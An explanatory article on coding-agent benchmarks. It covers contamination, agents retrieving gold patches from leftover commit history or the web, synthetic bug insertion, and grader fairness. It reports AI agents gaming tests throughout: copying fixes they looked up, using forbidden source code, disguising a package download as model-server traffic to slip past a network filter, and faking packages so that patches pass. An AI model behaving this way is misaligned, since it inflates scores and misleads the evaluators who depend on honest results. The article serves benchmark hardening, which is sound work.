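A task built from a merged pull request has a public solution before the task exists. A model whose training ended before that solution was published cannot have memorized it, but can still retrieve it during the test if the environment contains a copy or gives access to one.

An agent can find a task's solution in three main places during the test. The container's copy of the repository may include commits made after the fix. The container may also hold a newer release of the same software, or let the agent install one. The web also has the pull request, the corrected file and sometimes a copy of the benchmark. These are faults in how the test was built, and its makers can correct them however old the task is.

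### Later commits in SWE-bench's containers

The research organization Epoch AI described the risk before anyone had reported a case. SWE-bench's setup script downloaded each project with its full history, reset the files to the commit before the fix and removed the link to GitHub. Resetting changes the visible files, but later commits can stay in storage. Epoch AI thought a model should see the earlier history, as a human developer would, but warned that a "sophisticated cheating model" might reach the later history too. It considered this unlikely with the models of the time. It left the history in its own containers, which had to match the originals.

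In 2025 Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents were finding these later commits. The benchmark's maintainers had believed that their code hid the commits. They said that only recent models had exploited the flaw, in a small fraction of runs, but that nobody yet had an automatic way to check old runs. Naman Jain notes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 article from Cursor, that SWE-bench has since removed the later history from its containers, with further cleanup in early 2026.

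The same fault can affect training. In reinforcement learning, a copied fix earns the same reward as an original one, so a model may learn to look for fixes to copy. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes this happening to Qwen3-32B in uncorrected containers. Xiaomi measured it by counting phrases such as the command that lists every commit, which is a rough measure because programmers also use it for ordinary purposes. The company then cleaned its training containers and switched to SWE-bench's repaired ones for testing.

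The problem extends beyond SWE-bench. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (May 2026), from the AI company Poolside, reported that agents could retrieve solutions in all four agent benchmarks it used, through leftover repository history or web search. Poolside removed the history and offered its fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. A judge model and human reviewers then found no significant retrieval of solutions in Poolside's own runs.

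### The same fault in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro came out at about the time the fault in SWE-bench was discovered, and it had the same fault. Dan and colleagues cite one public report of it from 2025 and another from 2026. The fault became widely known in May 2026 through Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve had found that SWE-Bench Pro's containers held each project's full history, including the gold patch. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 used this history in more than 12% of the runs that Datacurve reviewed, while most other models did not, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026).

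According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June 2026 because of this copying. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that the firm added DeepSWE in the same update, but gives no reason for the change.

Leftover history alone didn't require dropping SWE-Bench Pro, because it is a fault in the containers, not the tasks. But the benchmark also had many broken tasks, which changing the containers' history could not fix.

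### How far scores fell without access

Cursor measured retrieval in two ways. First, an AI auditor read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. A transcript records the commands an agent ran and their output. The auditor also saw the task description, but not whether the attempt had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix. Across all attempts, the model found the fix on the web in 57% and in the commit history in 9%. Naman Jain gives no error rate for the auditor.

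Cursor then ran the tests again with the commit history hidden and internet access limited to package downloads. This table gives some of the results:

| Benchmark | Model and reasoning setting | Open access | Restricted access | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8, max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
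| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8, low | 79.5% | 74.4% | 5.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Restricting access changed the ranking as well as the scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by nearly three points with open access but trailed it by more than four with restricted access. Cursor's copies of the containers predated SWE-bench's repair, so scores might fall less with the repaired containers.

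The 63% figure is compatible with a fall of only 14 points. Opus 4.8 solved about 637 tasks with open access, and it had looked up the fix for about 401 of them. With restricted access it solved about 534, or 103 fewer. If it still solved every task whose fix it hadn't looked up, it also solved about 298 of the 401 without help, so it could have written roughly three-quarters of the looked-up fixes itself.

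Dan and colleagues found something similar while repairing SWE-Bench Pro. An unnamed model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%). Dan and colleagues also cite another repair project, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, in which blocking access turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes, which suggests that chance explains little of the drop.

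The effect of retrieval on a score is therefore

inflation = c × u,

where c is the share of all tasks solved with a retrieved fix and u is the share of those that the model can't solve without one. For Opus 4.8, c is about 55% and u about 26%, which gives the 14 points. Datacurve's 12% for Claude Opus 4.6 would mean an inflation of only three or four points at similar values of u, even if every copied fix passed. This makes it less surprising that Cursor measured a fall of under one point for that model on SWE-Bench Pro.

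Naman Jain concludes that retrieval is far more common with newer, more sophisticated models. The results support this for Claude. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, Opus 4.7 lost 1.6 to 5.1 points, and Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 to 9.1 points, depending on the reasoning setting. OpenAI's models don't follow this pattern, as GPT-5.5 lost no more than GPT-5.4.

Retrieval may not keep increasing in newer Claude models either. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. Their set-up differed from Cursor's, which matters because Cursor saw more retrieval attempts when it told models to keep working without stopping.

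### What a sealed environment needs

A repository's commit history can contain the solution, so the benchmark's makers have to remove every commit from after the starting point, along with any labels or temporary records that point to those commits. Cursor and CAIS hide the whole history, give the agent a repository with a fresh one, and restore the original only for grading. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes removing only the history from after the original issue. Automatic pipelines can remove later commits when they build a container, as Kuaishou's does. It also removes commit metadata and other traces of the solution, according to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*.

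The simplest way to restrict network access is to block known sites. CAIS blocks five GitHub addresses and warns that its measures may not be complete. Such a list doesn't cover copies of the solution on other sites. In one of Cursor's runs, an agent found a page that reproduced SWE-bench's hidden tests and gold patches.

It is safer to block everything except what the test needs. In the new version of SWE-Bench Pro, the container can reach only the server that runs the model. Dan and colleagues also had to switch off web tools that run outside the container, where its restrictions don't apply. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model's server, and the network filter blocked it.

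**Package versions.** Cursor's restricted set-up, a control Naman Jain calls "best-effort", still lets agents download packages. If the project under test is itself a package, an agent may be able to download a newer release that contains the fix. A package index limited by date, like the one SWE-bench-Live uses to build its environments, would prevent this if it also applied during the test.

The container's tools need the same care. One task from SWE-bench Multilingual concerns a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the container's copy of jq, which was newer than the fix. The bug didn't appear, so the agent inferred that somebody had already fixed it and began looking for the fix.

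**Grading.** With the network closed, some agents that couldn't download a package made a fake version of it inside the container. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling did too. Dan and colleagues found that these answers passed in the agent's own container but failed in a fresh one, because the fake package wasn't part of the submitted patch. They now apply every patch to a clean copy before grading. They also inspect the patches, since an agent could include a fake package in the patch itself.

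A sealed task must still be possible to solve. If the original fix relied on a new package, an agent without network access can't install it. Kuaishou therefore makes such dependency changes in advance, unless they are part of what the task tests. Dan and colleagues added facts about the environment to five task descriptions, such as the lack of a network or the exact version of a dependency. They reopen the network for grading because 32 tasks need to download something then.

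### What sealing costs in realism

Programmers read a project's history to find out when a bug appeared or why someone wrote a line a certain way. They also search the web for documentation and other people's reports of the same error. An agent that does these things well is more useful, but a test that blocks access to both the history and the web doesn't measure these skills.

Hiding the whole history, as Cursor and CAIS do, gives up more realism than necessary, because commits from before the fix don't contain the solution. The software company Superconductor keeps those commits and removes the rest, so agents can use the earlier history as they would at work.

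The web is harder to divide in this way, because the same site may host both a library's documentation and the fix. Artificial Analysis therefore leaves the internet open in FrontierCode-AA 2.0, its current test of repository changes, and checks the transcripts afterwards. Its scanner gives zero to any attempt that used the original pull request or downloaded the corrected code. It passes less clear cases, such as a download from a copy of the repository, to a judge model. For Terminal-Bench, another test in the index, the judge must consider what the agent obtained, not which sites it visited. The agent may read a library's manual, and it may search for a solution as long as it doesn't find one.

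Giving zero for retrieved fixes keeps the test realistic, but the score then measures both how well a model programs and how often it avoids looking up the answer. A retrieved fix counts as a failure even if the model could have written it. If Cursor had applied this rule to its open-access run, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 73% when it had to work without access.

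Naman Jain prefers tests built from private repositories, because agents can then use the web freely without finding the fix there. That works only if the agent can't reach the company's own records. Superconductor found that agents working on its codebase had searched for the original pull request. It lists 12 such runs, ten by Grok 4.5 and two by Composer 2.5. It has since blocked direct web access, in addition to cleaning the repository's history.

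### Telling retrieval from memory

A model that reproduces a gold patch may have found it during the test or learned it in training. Testing the same model with and without access helps to separate the two, and so does comparing old tasks with new ones:

| | Task older than the training cutoff | Task newer than the training cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Open environment | Skill, memory and retrieval | Skill and retrieval |
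| Sealed environment | Skill and memory | Skill |

The difference between the rows shows how much access raises a model's score. If the old and new tasks are equally hard, the difference between the columns shows the effect of memory. The columns need to be compared in a sealed environment, because otherwise a model can look up the fixes it doesn't remember, and the new tasks may seem as easy as the old ones.

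The fall in score after sealing may overstate retrieval, because the agent also loses legitimate help such as documentation. Private tasks could show by how much. Suppose that sealing lowers a model's score by D<sub>public</sub> on public tasks and by D<sub>private</sub> on similar private tasks whose solutions it could never reach. The second fall can come only from the loss of legitimate help, so the part due to retrieval is

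r = D<sub>public</sub> − D<sub>private</sub>.

If a model lost 14 points on the public tasks and 3 on the private ones, retrieval would account for 11 of the 14 points. Cursor has a private benchmark, CursorBench, but Naman Jain doesn't report this comparison.

Transcripts provide more direct evidence about individual tasks. If an agent opened the original pull request and then submitted nearly the same code, it probably copied the fix. If it wrote the same code without opening anything that contained the fix, it may have remembered the fix, although a short fix may just be the obvious one. A transcript that shows an agent looking up the fix doesn't rule out memory, because the model may have remembered that a later release fixed the bug and used that knowledge to find the code.

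## Tasks made by altering or removing existing code

Most of the repository benchmarks described so far depend on somebody finding and fixing a bug. A pipeline can instead create tasks at any time by breaking or deleting part of some working code and asking a model to repair it. The project's existing tests can check the repair, and one repository can supply thousands of tasks. The weakness is that the correct answer is often the original code, which may have been public for years.

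### SWE-smith

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) altered or removed existing code in 128 Python repositories to produce 50,137 tasks, mainly for training. It built one environment for each project's latest version and then created as many tasks as possible inside it, whereas SWE-bench found tasks first and then built environments for them. An agent installed each project and ran its tests, and a person checked the installation steps. The human work took about 20 hours in total.

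The pipeline can create a bug in five ways. In this table, the cost per task is the cost per candidate divided by the share of candidates that break a test.

| Method | Candidates that break a test | Tasks | Cost per candidate | Cost per task | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program alters a function, for example by removing a condition or swapping an operator | 40.2% | 15,641 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
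| A language model inserts a bug into a function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38¢ | 0.7¢ | 3 |
| A language model rewrites a function from its header and description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93¢ | 11¢ | 24 |
| A language model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53¢ | 16¢ | 14 |
| A program combines several bugs from the same file or module | 96.9% | 10,092 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

SWE-smith keeps an altered version of the code only if the alteration makes at least one passing test fail. This reverses SWE-bench's check, which requires a patch to make at least one failing test pass. The broken tests become the fail-to-pass tests, and the gold patch undoes the alteration.

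A language model then writes the issue from the alteration, the code of one randomly chosen broken test and the output of the test run, and includes code that reproduces the bug. Yang and colleagues did this for about 10,000 tasks and spent $1,360 in total. At 2.54 cents per issue, writing one for every task would have brought the total to about $2,400, or five cents per task, compared with roughly $8 for each of SWE-bench-Live's Python tasks.

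Combined bugs break a median of 15 tests, so issue text based mainly on one of those tests may not mention everything the solution has to fix. The SymPy task in SWE-bench Verified has the same problem.

### SWE-Hub

*SWE-Hub* (2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Baidu that extends this approach to more languages and larger tasks. An agent first makes each repository runnable in a container, and three generators then create tasks from it:

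- SWE-Scale follows SWE-smith's method and produces many small bugs, each confined to a limited part of the code.
- Bug Agent creates faults that involve several files or modules, such as a change in one component that breaks an assumption in another. The symptom may appear far from the altered code.
- SWE-Architect removes much of a project's code and asks for it to be built again from a written specification, usually with hidden tests.

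Bug Agent's issue reports describe what a user would notice, with logs, steps to reproduce the problem and the expected behaviour. They leave out the cause and any names in the code that would point to it. *SWE-Hub* presents this as protection against answer leakage, but it only prevents leakage through the task description. A model that memorized the original code in training can still reproduce it.

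### A new question with an old answer

Django's login fix of June 2019 shows how this could happen. The fix added two lines that stop a login attempt if the username or password is missing. A pipeline could turn them into a new task today:

1. It deletes the two lines from the current version of Django.
2. It runs the existing tests. The one that requires zero database queries when there is no password now fails, so the task is valid.
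3. A language model writes an issue, which reports that a login attempt without a password still reaches the database.
4. The solver passes by putting the two lines back.

No training set could contain this issue, but the answer has been public since 2019, and GPT-5.2 reproduced both lines in OpenAI's contamination probe. (SWE-smith excludes SWE-bench's 12 repositories, so it doesn't contain this task.)

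The fix for an ordinary GitHub issue normally comes after the report, but the answer to an inserted bug is the original code, which existed before the task. For contamination, the relevant date is therefore when programmers wrote that code. A pipeline could use only code written after a model's training cutoff, but it would then have to wait for new code, which gives up part of the method's advantage.

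Retrieval during the test is also harder to prevent. In the Django task, the earlier commits and every package release since the fix contain the answer, so the makers would have to hide those as well as later commits and releases.

SWE-smith's figures give a rough idea of how often a model can restore missing code. When a model rewrote functions from their headers and descriptions, 35% of its versions broke a test. Other versions must have been wrong in ways the tests didn't cover. When a model inserted bugs on purpose, 56% of them broke a test. If the tests caught the same share of bad rewrites, about 63% (35/56) of the rewritten functions were wrong, and the model restored more than a third correctly without seeing their code. It may have done so through skill rather than memory, since a clear description can be enough to write a short function.

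### Finding the fault

A model that has memorized the original code still has to find which part has changed. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 36% of 17,906 attempts at SWE-smith tasks, compared with 58.2% on SWE-bench Verified with the same scaffold. The SWE-smith tasks came from popular packages whose code the model was probably trained on, so this exposure can't have made the repairs trivial. People had reviewed the SWE-bench Verified tasks but not these, so some of the failures may have come from unclear issue descriptions.

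Newer agents find this much easier when they have a good bug report. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can discover bugs in interactive software by using it. When five agents had to find the bugs themselves, they passed between 35.0% and 51.5% of the tasks. With a prompt that described the bug and the expected behaviour, all five passed between 96.0% and 96.5%, even though they still had to find the faulty code.

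Having to diagnose the bug therefore protects a task only if the description leaves some diagnosis to do. SWE-smith's issues include code that triggers the bug, which makes the cause easier to trace. Bug Agent's reports probably leave more of the diagnosis to the solver, especially when the symptom appears in a different module from the fault.

### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) removes all of the source code. The agent receives the documentation and a compiled program that it can run but not read, and has to write a program that behaves the same way, in any programming language. The 200 tasks come from open-source projects ranging from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter.

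Another agent writes the tests. It has access to the source code, tries many inputs on the original program and turns the results into tests. The original program must pass each test reliably, and a dummy program must fail it. There are 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 projects, these tests ran 79.7% of the lines of code on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests.

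The tests check only the program's external behavior, so they rarely require a function name that the task doesn't state. The solver can run the original program to see what a given input should produce, but it may still miss an input that the tests cover.

The container has no internet access, source code or commit history. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access in a separate trial, a panel of nine AI judges found that the three stronger models cheated in 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the source code, which the instructions had forbidden. The judges often disagreed, for instance about whether an agent could read the code of other packages the program used, so the team blocked the internet entirely.

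None of the nine models tested at the launch in May 2026 passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of the programs, Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.6%. The other six, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't reach 95% on any. The difference may be partly because some models stopped working sooner. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 model calls per program, and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475.

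**Is it recitation?** The source code of all 200 programs is public. Ofir Press (2026), a co-author of both SWE-bench and ProgramBench, argues that first scores of about 0% show that models don't memorize the answers. The full-pass score is weak evidence for this, because it is so strict. If a program had a 99.5% chance of passing each of 770 tests, and the tests were independent, its chance of passing them all would be

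0.995<sup>770</sup> ≈ 0.02,

or 2%. A model could remember most of a program and still score zero. The 95% measure supports Press better, since a model that could recite whole programs should reach it often. But a low first score doesn't show where later gains come from. SWE-bench's scores also started near zero, and OpenAI later found models that could reproduce some of its gold patches.

The solutions don't look like copies. Those that passed at least 75% of the tests had a median length of 1,173 lines and a median of three files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. A model could still have reused a remembered algorithm in a shorter program.

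Yang and colleagues also made the models write in a different programming language from the original, which should lower the score of a model that relies on remembered code. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, those of the three GPT models each rose by 4.2%, and the rest hardly changed. The rise shows that changing the language can affect scores for reasons unrelated to memory, such as a model being better at the new language. The Claude models may have scored lower because they could no longer rely on remembered code or because they had to use a less suitable language. A model may also be able to translate code it remembers, so changing the language does not rule out memory.

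In presenting *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks designed to avoid faults it found in the original benchmark, Vetto also argues that a model may have seen a program's code without being able to get from the program's behaviour back to that code. It compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. The comparison is less convincing when the agent knows which program it is rebuilding, such as SQLite, because it can then start from the name, as it would have in training. In early trials of ProgramBench with internet access, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes identified the project, typically from its help text, and downloaded the source.

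### Renaming and rewriting the code

Benchmark makers can also disguise the code before testing. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* tested four such changes, each separately and all four together.

Renaming uses one dictionary for the whole project, so if Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, every other name containing "Query" will contain "Ledger" instead. A translator converts the names in the agent's commands back to the real ones, so the project still runs. The other changes alter the files themselves, and the program accepts a new version only if the pass-to-pass tests still pass and the fail-to-pass tests still fail.

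| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Files, classes and functions renamed | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Code reordered within files | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code around the bug rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Rewriting the code around the bug lowered scores by only 1.2 to 2.8 points, compared with 6.0 to 7.4 for renaming, even though rewriting should interfere most directly with a memorized fix. Under the full disguise, agents spent more than 80% of their additional steps finding their way around the project and less than 20% editing and testing. Familiar names seem to have helped the models mainly to find the right place in the code.

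Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest fall, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of memorization. Its score may have fallen more because memory matters more on those tasks, but the difference could also be due to the model, which wasn't tested on the other 200.

The disguise may also make a project harder for someone who has never seen it. For example, "ledger suite" is a misleading name for a `QuerySet`, which represents a database query. A further test, on questions about three projects outside SWE-bench, suggests that remembered fixes don't explain all of the loss. GPT-5.4 mini's score fell from 70.35 to 65.71 out of 100 under the disguise, although the questions didn't ask for a fix. DeepSeek's score fell by only about half a point.

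A pipeline that inserts bugs could disguise the project first and then break it. In the Django example, a solver would then see unfamiliar names and rewritten code, and the original two lines might no longer fit. But a solver that recognized the login method could still recall that the method should check for a missing password, so a disguise hides the location of the fault better than it hides what the code should do.

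### Are inserted bugs as hard as real ones?

SWE-smith compares its tasks' difficulty with SWE-bench's using a model trained on human ratings of SWE-bench tasks. On a scale from 1 to 9, the model gave SWE-smith's bugs an average of 5.27 to 5.72, depending on how the bugs were made, and SWE-bench's tasks an average of 5.01. But the model was right only about three-quarters of the time, and its predictions of difficulty may not match how often models solve the tasks.

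Studies that tested models on different kinds of bugs found that the way a bug arises affects how hard it is for models. For *BugPilot* (2025), an agent created some bugs by breaking code on purpose and others by accident while trying to add a feature, as programmers do. Both kinds were harder than SWE-smith's bugs for the three models tested, and the accidental ones were the hardest. *BugPilot* describes the deliberate bugs as typically far simpler than real ones.

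*RTLReviewBench* (2026) found a similar difference in hardware designs. Twelve language models reviewed 42 designs, once with a small artificial bug and once with a bug that a language model had made while writing the design. They missed the artificial bug in 9 of 504 reviews and the model's bug in 28 of 504. An artificial bug often changes one visible symbol, such as a comparison sign, while the model's bugs are in code that looks right. The results are less certain than the number of reviews suggests, because they come from only 42 designs, but ten of the twelve models showed the same pattern. The result may not apply to human mistakes, since the bugs that weren't artificial came from a language model.

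*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a way to make inserted bugs more realistic by training a model on real bug fixes in reverse, so that it learns to turn correct code into the kind of faulty code programmers write. Every model tested solved fewer of these tasks than of those in SWE-bench Verified or earlier synthetic sets, and their difficulty was close to that of the expert-written DeepSWE.

Models score lower on these tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, but this is weak evidence that the tasks are difficult, because models have memorized some SWE-bench Verified solutions and faulty tasks would also lower the scores. Still, if models could usually repair an inserted bug by recalling the original lines, they would probably have scored higher.

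## Expert-written tasks as an alternative to automatic collection

A pipeline that breaks working code can keep producing new questions, but many of the answers have been public for years. Benchmark makers can avoid this by paying engineers to invent a change that nobody has published, implement it and write tests for it. Supporters also argue that this approach produces fairer tests.

### The case against inherited tests

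Programmers who add tests to a pull request want to confirm that their change works, and have no reason to define every other acceptable solution. Automatic pipelines use these tests to judge solutions the programmers never considered. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) gives this as a reason for writing tasks from scratch, citing OpenAI's two audits as evidence.

Aggarwal and Hu give an example from SWE-bench Verified. The bug reported in the issue is that Django's `add` filter returns an empty string when it should join an ordinary string to a "lazy" one, whose value Django works out only when needed. One of the grading tests adds two lazy integers, a case that isn't in the issue. A fix inside the filter solves the reported problem but fails that test.

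Inherited tests can also be too weak, because a test written for one fix may not catch the mistakes in another. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and regraded 11,041 patches from the top 30 submissions that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it to fifth place.

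Aggarwal and Hu put the upper limit for the opposite error at 33 to 60 tasks per submission. The figure of 73 may also be too high, since strengthened tests can add unstated requirements. But the two errors are similar in size, so they can partly cancel out in a total score while many individual results are wrong.

### Details the task never states

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured one kind of unfair test on a larger scale. A "specification-oracle gap" exists when passing a test requires a detail that the task description doesn't give, such as the name of a constant, the path of a file or the exact text of a message. ("Oracle" is a term for whatever decides whether a program's output is correct.)

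Ding's audit program covers five programming languages. It examines the tests without running them and classifies every name, path and fixed value they depend on. On examples not used to develop it, 89.2% of the gaps it reported were real, and it found 92.9% of all the real gaps.

In the SWE-Milestone benchmark, 25 of the 98 graded milestones had a test that depended on a name or path that was neither stated nor possible to infer. Ding compared build units, the parts of a project that compile together, across 35 published runs. Units with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one.

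Units with gaps might also be harder for other reasons, so Ding tested the effect directly by withholding a single hidden name from the reference solution. The unit's tests then failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases.

Agents still passed 19.4% of the time. If a missing name nearly always stops the tests from compiling, they must usually have supplied the name themselves. Some of these passes could come from units that were flagged by mistake. If those made up 11% of the flagged units and passed as often as ordinary units, they would account for about 6 of the 19 percentage points. In the remaining cases, agents probably guessed or remembered the name.

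Removing the affected tests barely changed the ranking of models, as expected if a missing name hinders every agent. It did change scores within individual repositories, and the differences favoured agents that reproduced the original names.

Ding also audited four other benchmarks. Gaps affected a third or more of the tasks where the descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, but almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to match their tests. Careful screening of collected tasks, like expert writing, therefore seems to prevent these gaps. However, the audit covers only names, paths and fixed values. Aggarwal and Hu's broader check flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified, despite its human review.

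### ExpertCrowd-SWE

ExpertCrowd-SWE has 100 tasks based on 87 open-source projects in 11 languages. It was made by Toptal, a company with a network of more than 30,000 engineers and other specialists. Toptal's *Top-MC Benchmark Released, Exposes Frontier Model Limitations in Management Consulting* (2026) describes ExpertCrowd as the company's platform for training and improving AI models, so Toptal has a commercial interest in arguing for expert-written tasks.

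An author starts from a fixed commit of a project they know well and writes a short request, the way a senior engineer might assign work to a colleague. The median request has 148 words, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Authors may not use a bug that somebody has already fixed in public. They may use AI to set up the environment, but not to come up with the task or solve it. A reviewer must approve the draft before the author builds anything.

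Each grader consists of weighted criteria, most of which test the program through its public interface, so a solution doesn't need to match the author's internal names. The basic score is

r = Σ w<sub>i</sub>c<sub>i</sub>,

where c<sub>i</sub> is the result on criterion i, from 0 to 1, and the weights w<sub>i</sub> add up to 1. Some criteria are "blockers", which limit the total if the solution fails them. A solution that earns 0.85 but fails a blocker with a limit of 0.60 scores 0.60. Fourteen tasks also have "gates", such as a rule against editing the project's own tests, and breaking one reduces the score to zero.

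Every grader must give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the untouched project and a version with only a comment added. To test some graders more rigorously, authors wrote alternative correct solutions for 35 tasks, deliberate cheats for 30, and lazy or empty attempts for 42.

The alternative solutions are the most useful check because they test whether the grader accepts more than one correct answer. The other 65 tasks have none, so their fairness depends on the author's care and a senior engineer's review. Scale AI used a stronger check when it repaired SWE-Bench Pro, because it required fresh solutions.

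### Scores on the 100 tasks

Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models in October 2026, with five scored attempts per task:

| Model | Average score | 95% margin | Attempts with full marks | Tasks with full marks in all five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | ±4.7 | 26.6% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | ±5.5 | 23.4% | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | ±3.7 | 8.6% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (99 tasks) | 40.0% | ±4.3 | 3.8% | 1 |
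| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | ±3.3 | 1.0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | ±3.7 | 3.0% | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | ±3.5 | 1.0% | 0 |

The average score includes partial credit, so it isn't comparable with a resolved rate on SWE-bench. The share of attempts that earn full marks is closer to a resolved rate, and it is 26.6% for the best model.

The margins of error account for the choice of tasks. Margins based only on repeated attempts, like those SWE-rebench publishes, would be between 0.4 and 1.9 points. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra could be due to chance (95% interval −1.4 to +9.7 points). The lead also depends on how unfinished attempts are scored. Vrdoljak and colleagues replaced attempts that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5. If those 27 had counted as zeros, Opus 5.5 would have scored roughly 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra.

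Toptal selected the 100 tasks for being difficult for current models, so the low scores don't measure what share of ordinary engineering work these models can do. If Toptal chose tasks that some of the models in the table or their close relatives had failed, this also lowered those models' scores relative to the others.

Difficult tasks and partial credit make the models easier to tell apart. Four models (the two leaders in the table, plus Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) score within 0.9 points of each other on DeepSWE, an expert-written benchmark that marks tasks pass or fail. The same four span 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Some of that gap may not reflect a difference in skill, because the two benchmarks also give models different tools.

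On the hardest task, which involves the CirC compiler, all seven models averaged between 2.3% and 2.7%. The task may be extremely difficult, or its grader may require something the request doesn't make clear. Similar failures in SWE-Bench Pro sometimes disappeared after Scale AI corrected the task description.

### Tests that adapt to the solution

Senior SWE-Bench, from Snorkel AI, has 100 tasks drawn from pull requests dated February 2026 or later. Their solutions are therefore public, but experts write the requests and plan the tests. One task asks for a way to run evaluations in several steps. The original programmer put the steps in a folder called `steps`, but `phases` would have worked as well. A test written in advance would have to require one name, so the request would have to state it.

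Snorkel AI instead uses a "validation agent" for tasks like this:

1. An expert writes a recipe that describes what to test without fixing the names.
2. The validation agent reads the submitted code and writes test scripts that fit it.
3. A language model reviews the scripts and can ask for changes.
4. The scripts run like ordinary tests, with no model involved.

This lets the agent accept either folder name, but it can introduce new errors. The validation agent may misread an unusual solution and write a test that fails it unfairly. It may also take a mistake in the code for a deliberate choice and write tests that accept it. The agent writes different tests for different submissions, and may do so even for the same submission if it is graded twice.

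Snorkel AI acknowledges the randomness and the added cost. It runs the process repeatedly on the reference solution, which must pass, and on an empty one, which must fail. The reviewing model can discard a result if the tests are invalid or the agent seems to be helping the solution pass. These checks don't cover the hardest cases, which are correct solutions that differ from the reference and bad ones that look reasonable. Snorkel AI says it also tests multiple reference solutions, but it gives no error rate.

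*SWEeper-Bench*, whose verifier agent tests web applications in a browser, does report error rates. Two versions of the verifier passed the faulty program in less than 1% of checks and the reference fix in 99.8%, and they cost $0.16 and $0.64 per task. But the faulty program and the reference fix are again the two easiest programs to judge.

The choice of grading model may also affect scores. *Senior SWE-Bench (v2026.06)* (Ehrenberg, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its default validation agent but lets users replace it. Evaluators who use different agents could therefore get different scores for the same patches, and an agent might more easily interpret code written by a closely related model.

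The main score adds judgements about quality. A "tasteful" solution must pass the tests, avoid excessive code, follow the project's practices and not be too much worse than the expert's version. According to Snorkel AI, GPT-5.4 passes the tests in 41.1% of attempts but produces a tasteful solution in only 16.8%. These standards are closer to what a maintainer wants, but the comparison with the expert's version may again favour solutions that resemble the original.

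Models can also look up solutions that are public. Snorkel AI removed 26 tasks from a score in its launch results after detecting behaviour such as GitHub searches.

### What expert tasks cost

ExpertCrowd-SWE doesn't report hours or costs per task, but the repair of SWE-Bench Pro suggests a minimum for the time. Engineers spent 404 hours checking flagged tasks, or about 50 minutes for each of the 480 that Scale AI changed or removed. Writing a new task takes much more work, because the author must also solve it and build the grader. Thirty-nine experts contributed to ExpertCrowd-SWE, but the final tasks came from only 17 of them.

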